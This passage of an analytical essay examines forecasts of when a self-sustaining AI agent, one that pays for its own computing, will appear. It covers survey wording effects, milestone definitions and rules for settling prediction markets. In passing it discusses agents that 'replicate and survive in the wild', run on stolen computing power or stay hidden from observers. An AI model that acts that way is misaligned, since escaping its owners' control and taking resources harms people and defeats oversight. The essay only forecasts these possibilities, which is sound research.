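over all the tasks, where the outcome is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only modestly better than that. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or sooner would have worsened the score to about 0.27 or 0.29, so there was no strong bias in either direction. But AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. For an agent that sells essays or software,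 the first error matters more. For a self-sufficient population that needs robots, the second does.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also judged the researchers' overall expectations "just right" in 2023. It counted writing high school essays as a milestone AI had reached, but Levermore ruled that AI had not yet reached it, so the result of even a settled forecast can depend on who scores it.

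More recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and results on some tests were near the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible. LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on coding tests and time horizons in 2025 and 2026.

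Predictions also differed on when AI would match top human forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quotes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Cowen was much closer than Silver, since the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would surpass them, rather than match them, was 2028, so it could still prove accurate.

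### Forecasting communities

The AI Digest respondents were much more accurate about test scores. In late 2024 and early 2025, they forecast the best results that AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
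| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Late respondents had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a belief that powerful AI was near doesn't explain the result. LEAP's panelists forecast results on different tests, so we can't tell from the two groups' records which is better at forecasting AI.

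Nobody can score Metaculus' AGI forecast until AGI arrives, but its revisions offer some evidence about its accuracy. Between October 2022 and December 2025, the forecast date moved from 2040 to May 2033. If forecasters use all the available evidence, their revisions should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups it reviewed had brought their dates forward in recent years, which suggests that they had all been underestimating progress. They could now be overcorrecting, and 80,000 Hours considers none of the five especially reliable.

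### Two closed markets

Two closed questions on Manifold come closer to self-sustaining agents. The first, *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, was about whether models could "replicate and survive in the wild". It would settle as Yes only if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models could do this, and otherwise as No on 1 January 2026. None of them is known to have made that claim, so under the rules it should have settled as No.

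That outcome is weak evidence of Amodei's accuracy, because his range ran to 2028. The outcome also depended on what a few companies chose to announce. One trader wrote that the possibility of a claim by Amodei was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

The second market, on Manifold, required an AI to earn more than $10,000 by the start of 2026, beginning with an internet connection and at most $100. The rules excluded theft, gambling and financial trading but let the AI hire people, for instance to sign contracts. No such success is on record, and the largest documented earnings by a comparable agent are a few dozen dollars, so this market almost certainly settled as No too.

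In mid-December 2025, with about two weeks left, its 52 traders still had the price at 11%. If the rate were constant, an 11% chance in two weeks would imply a more than 90% chance within a year. Hardly anyone can have believed that, given what agents were earning. More likely, traders were unsure how the market would settle, or weren't interested in correcting the price for play money.

The sceptics were apparently right on both questions, but two cases are too few to judge a market's accuracy. A trader who bets No on every surprising claim about AI will look accurate until one of the claims comes true.

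### Test scores and effects in the world

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's test scores, but that doesn't mean AI has changed the world faster than they expected. Agents can pass a hard coding test without companies changing how they work, and an agent that needs customers depends on both its own abilities and those changes.

The record on real-world effects is mixed. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12) by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure that was too low, but Epoch AI calculates that typical reasoning from the correct one would still have led to at most $19 billion. Cotra, who had overestimated nearly all the test scores, also underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion.

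The same respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did. They did better on OpenAI's risk ratings, giving a 65% chance that the company would raise its rating for model autonomy from low to medium, which it did.

Company leaders have tended to err in the opposite direction, expecting AI to take over work too soon. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this wasn't true even at Anthropic. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that the share was above 90% in September, so the forecast was at most about a year early for that company.

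Forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions* show a similar contrast. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Models reached eight hours months early at METR's 50% success threshold, although at 80% Mythos Preview managed only about three hours. Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, thought that by 2026 AI would probably do any screen-based job better, faster and cheaper than a person. In November 2026, the best agent matched human professionals on 41% of freelance projects, even with the clients and instructions already provided.

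These errors don't justify moving the forecast date for a self-sustaining agent by a fixed number of years. Past underestimates of test scores are a reason to expect the necessary skills sooner than experts say. AI revenue also grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, but it went to companies with brands, sales staff and bank accounts. Metaculus members appear to expect a long delay between AI gaining the necessary abilities and running a business independently. In mid-2025, their median date for an AI openly running a company above a certain size was August 2053, about 20 years after the date they gave for AGI that December.

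## Why do the estimates differ so widely?

Estimates range from "perhaps already" to "fifty years or never", partly because forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do. Much of the range would remain even if they agreed on this, because they forecast different events, answer in different formats and rely on news from different years. Researchers have measured some of these effects, and several are large.

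### Different thresholds

At the start of 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI already existed. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Planned Obsolescence recounts that the policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition, and that Cotra was among those who disagreed. Two people assessing the same model could therefore give different dates for AGI, 2025 if they agreed with Ball and later if they agreed with Cotra.

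Cotra has since proposed three thresholds, which depend on what would happen to a sector if everyone who works in it stopped. Farm output would currently fall by 100%, because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle. A sector reaches "adequacy" when its output would first fall by less than 100%, meaning that machines can keep it going by themselves, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer wins more games per dollar alone than with a human partner.

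Each threshold applies to both AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, so there are six milestones. The table's parity dates are Cotra's medians, as Redwood Research reports them, and the other dates come from her rough description in Planned Obsolescence.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, perhaps already | After research supremacy, but before production parity |
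| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of research parity | After production parity |

The wait from early 2026 is about two years for research adequacy, four for research parity and more than six for production parity. These figures fit Cotra's claim that changing the definition can easily "double or triple" the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

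Some differences in definition matter much less. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028, and about 26% for his stricter milestone of full automation. He presumably expects AI to improve quickly once it nears parity, so full automation would soon follow.

Greenblatt also points out that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's exaggerates the wait between them. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a median of two years and the same chance of finishing in every year. Either stage could take much longer than its median, so the project's median is about 4.8 years, not four. Subtracting the first stage's median leaves 2.8 years for the second, whose median is actually two. In Greenblatt's own forecasts, the medians for research parity and for AI that matches top experts at almost everything are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the step between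 them to take only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035.

On these thresholds, a self-sustaining agent falls close to adequacy. Suppose an agent earns $500 a month while its owner finds the customers and fixes its mistakes. If the owner left and its income fell to $8, it would have lost more than 98% of its earnings, but it could still pay a $7 computing bill. An agent that turns $100,000 into $1 million, or runs a large company, has to perform far better than that. Forecasts for those events should therefore be later than a forecast for the first self-sustaining agent, even when they come from the same person.

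### Different wording and formats

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the dates by which researchers gave a 50% chance of automating every task and of automating every occupation were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations, and that earlier surveys had shown a similar gap. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), respondents to the 2016 survey put the automation of all tasks 45 years away and of all jobs 120 years away, although the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent.

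Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

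Estimates for AI agents could easily differ because of how the question is worded. "When could an agent do everything it needs to support itself?" would probably get an earlier answer than "When will an agent run its own business?"

Estimates also depend on the format of the question. The survey team randomly assigned people to give either probabilities or years. For the question about tasks, people who gave probabilities put the 50% date 34 years away, at about 2057, while people who gave years put it 17 years away, at about 2040. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

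A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had a similar result. Respondents who gave years had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities. The question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length in an analysis that also included demographic characteristics. An effect of that size would shorten a seven-year forecast for a self-sustaining agent to three years, moving the date from late 2033 to late 2029. However, nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong for events that may be only a few years away.

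Small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues suspect that expertise and practice with numbers would shrink the effect.

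Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also have to use judgement when they fit and combine the answers. If someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 40, the analyst has to extrapolate the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Assuming the same chance in each year that the event hasn't already happened, and matching the 40-year answer, puts the median 64 years away. A curve that lets the yearly chance rise, and comes close to all three answers, puts it 56 years away.

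The choice of summary statistic can affect a headline date more than the underlying forecast does. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but the mean date was 2081 because a few people gave extremely late years. The title of *AI 2027* caused a similar confusion. Critics pointed out that the project's forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2030 or 2033 for a superhuman coder. *Comments on AI 2027* replied that the forecasters' single most likely year was about 2027. Both can be true, because in a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median.

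Forecasters may also make different assumptions without noticing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its members had never properly agreed whether to allow for government action to slow AI down, and that some had assumed there would be none. They now all forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, one of them gives a 60% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030. Someone who accepts this figure but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it would put the overall chance at 42%.

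### Different respondents

People who choose to work on advanced AI tend to expect it sooner. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors. That ten-year gap is smaller than the uncertainty within each group. Across all respondents, the median date was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

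Careful recruitment can keep this bias small. According to Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the AI Impacts surveys, the team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI venues, described the topic only vaguely and paid people to take part. Only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, however, were only 84% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and they expected machines to surpass people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

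By a rough calculation, the lower response rate among people who had studied in Asia had little effect on the average date. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would make up about 34% of the respondents. Their forecasts differed from the others' by 11 years, so the six-point shortfall would move the average by about eight months, compared with 17 years for the format of the question.

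Looser recruitment can have a larger effect. AI Digest's respondents came mostly through X and a newsletter, which may explain part of the 17-year gap between their estimates and those of the AI Impacts respondents.

AI companies' forecasts are harder to interpret. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt defined more precisely what the company seemed to mean and put the chance of it happening by then at around 6%. Anthropic's staff can see models that outsiders can't, but the company also benefits if investors believe that powerful AI is near. Readers can't tell from the prediction alone which of these influenced it more.

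Estimates can also appear to disagree because some are older than others. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to superforecasts from 2022, partly because they came before ChatGPT. The commenter adds that the forecasters had earned their reputations on near-term politics, and that this record may not carry over to a new technology. How quickly a forecast goes out of date depends on the news. AI researchers' date for machines that surpass people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. When hardly anyone updates a forecast, the predicted date can pass without being revised, as happened with the median date in the three-person Metaculus forecast for self-replicating AI.

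### Would anyone notice?

Even people who agree on the definition may give different dates, because some forecast when the agent will first exist and others forecast when it will be publicly known. The owner of a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret, and so does anyone whose agent runs on stolen computing power. If there were a 30% chance each year that somebody documented an existing agent, the median delay would be about two years. Two forecasters who both expect the agent in 2028 could then answer 2028 and 2030.

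Cotra expects a related problem in AI research. Nobody would hand a laboratory over to AI systems that could only just run it, so AI could pass the threshold of research adequacy without anyone noticing. But people have already released tens of thousands of small agents with little prospect of a profit. Forecasters can therefore observe many attempts, though very few of the agents' financial accounts are available to inspect.

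The claim that a self-sustaining agent may already exist is difficult to refute if many such agents would go unreported. Someone who starts with a 30% chance that one exists, and then sees no reports of any, should lower that estimate to about 4% if outsiders would have heard about 90% of such agents by now. If outsiders would have heard about only 30% of them, the estimate should fall to about 23%.

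False alarms make the milestone appear to arrive earlier. Wen announced an agent that "earns its existence" while also buying server credit for such agents, so a reader who trusted the announcement would date the milestone to February 2026. False alarms don't require dishonesty. An iLands agent's accounts can balance while the company pays part of the computing bill, because the accounts omit that part.

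### Rules for settling the question

A single word in a forecasting question's rules can decide how it is settled. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but Polymarket's question on an invasion settled as No. Astral Codex Ten explains that the rules required an offensive "intended to establish control" over some of the country's territory, and the operation didn't seem to have that aim.

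*Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends milestones based on real tasks with economic consequences, because a system can pass a simplified test with methods that don't work outside it. An agent's ability to pay its bills is a good example, but the definition must still specify how long the agent must do so, whose money it may use, how much help it may get and what evidence would count.

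The draft below gives a strict and a loose version of each rule. The last column applies them to the iLands agent that sold an essay for $8, assuming it kept the whole fee and spent at the platform's average rate.

| Clause | Strict rule | Loose rule | Verdict if only this rule is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running period | 180 days in a row | 30 days in a row | No: $8 pays for about 35 days |
| Source of funds | The agent's own income covers the full cost of its computing | Its income covers the price it pays | No: the company pays much of the cost |
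| Human help | After launch, nobody funds, repairs or steers the agent | The platform may also maintain the software its agents share | No: the company maintains that software |
| Proof | Someone with no stake checks complete accounts and logs | A credible published report is enough | No: only the sale is public |

Under the loose versions of all four rules, the first self-sustaining agent appeared in 2026. That agent fails the strict version of each rule, so it qualifies only if all four are loose.

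The required running period alone can move the date by months. iLands opened to the public on 27 July 2026, so no agent launched since then could complete 180 days before 23 January 2027, however much it earned. A longer period also makes an agent less likely to qualify because of one lucky month.

Whether the agent meets the rule on funds depends on how much of the computing cost the company pays, which it hasn't published. If the company pays half of the true cost, the $8 covers about 17 days of computing instead of 35, and the agent doesn't run long enough to meet even the loose requirement. Under either version, starting money and gifts shouldn't count as income, but stolen computing power should.

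The strict rule on help is meant to cover people who repair the agent's own program, not a hosting company that replaces broken disks as part of the rent. A company that maintains a shared platform is an intermediate case, and its work can reasonably count as a purchase only if the agents pay the full price.

Requiring strict proof would exclude some real successes. A criminal agent won't hand its accounts to an auditor, so the rules should also accept a reconstruction by outside investigators, but they shouldn't rely on a single source. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, whose rules relied on maps from a respected institute. A few hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a capture that hadn't happened. The market settled as Yes, and the false capture then disappeared from the map. A second source and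 a waiting period would have prevented the wrong settlement.

### Disagreement about the world

Some disagreement survives even the most careful wording, and it starts with the present. The AI Futures Project estimates when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In Daniel Kokotajlo's version, the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and the milestone arrives when the factor reaches 20. The wait is then

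5 × log₂(19 / (U − 1)) months

where U is today's uplift. Nobody knows U well. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an April survey, and Kokotajlo uses 2. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

| Present uplift | Wait | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
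| 2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |

People who accept the same milestone, target and rate of growth can therefore differ by two and a half years because they disagree about how useful AI is today. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, so the realistic range is narrower. For self-sustaining agents, nobody has published the equivalent measurement, which is how much an agent's income falls when its owner stops helping.

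Forecasters also disagree about how much to trust their own models. One AI Futures member's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model might have left something out. Another forecaster could reasonably lower them further or leave them unchanged.

New test results may not narrow the disagreement. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Among the AI Digest respondents, people with early and late dates predicted test scores about equally well, so next year's scores may not show whether the early or late forecasts are right.

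The dispute between Cotra and Lee about robots has the same difficulty. Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, which seems to support Cotra's view. But Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* cautions that production is still tiny and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Growth from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is some evidence that production can expand, but it doesn't show that factories will want millions.

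### Which spread is larger?

If definitions cause most of the disagreement, one person's dates for different milestones should be further apart than different people's dates for the same milestone. Few forecasters have published enough dates to check this. Cotra and Greenblatt come closest, because both gave medians for research parity and production parity in early 2026. (Greenblatt's version of production parity is somewhat stricter.)

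| | Research parity | Production parity | Gap between milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 2.4 years |
| Greenblatt | Early 2031 | Late 2034 | About 3.7 years |
| Gap between people | About 1 year | About 2.4 years | |

Changing the milestone moves the estimated date by about three years on average, and changing the forecaster moves it by about 1.7 years. The definition seems to matter nearly twice as much as the forecaster here, even though these milestones are much closer together than a self-sustaining agent and a self-sufficient AI population.

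In other comparisons, however, the choice of forecaster matters far more than the choice of definition. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave medians from 2028 to 2033 for a superhuman coder, and Cotra and Lee are at least 40 years apart on a self-sufficient AI population. Lee's own forecasts vary much less with the milestone, with perhaps a decade or more between AI that can direct human workers and AI that can manage without them.

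Definitions probably look important when the two people being compared are like-minded, and trivial when they are debating because they disagree. Cotra and Greenblatt use similar concepts, and Cotra commented on a draft of Greenblatt's post about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Lee, by contrast, has spent years reporting on robots that arrived late.

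The estimates are also less precise than they appear. Greenblatt wrote that his views had shifted moderately towards later dates within the previous week, and Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by more than a year in three months. A one-year gap between two forecasters could therefore disappear or double before either learned much. Subtracting medians also exaggerates the wait between milestones, so the average shift of three years from changing the milestone is probably too high.

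These comparisons are a good reason to ask about the definition first, since two people can agree on one in an afternoon and it can account for several years of the difference between their forecasts. The comparisons can't show how much people would still disagree about a self-sustaining agent. Lee's forecast is long mainly because of robot bodies, which an agent that sells essays doesn't need. In the debate, Cotra recalled a tweet in which Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. So Lee and Cotra might be much closer on an agent that works entirely online. They might also disagree about whether it could find customers or keep its accounts open, but nobody has published their answers.
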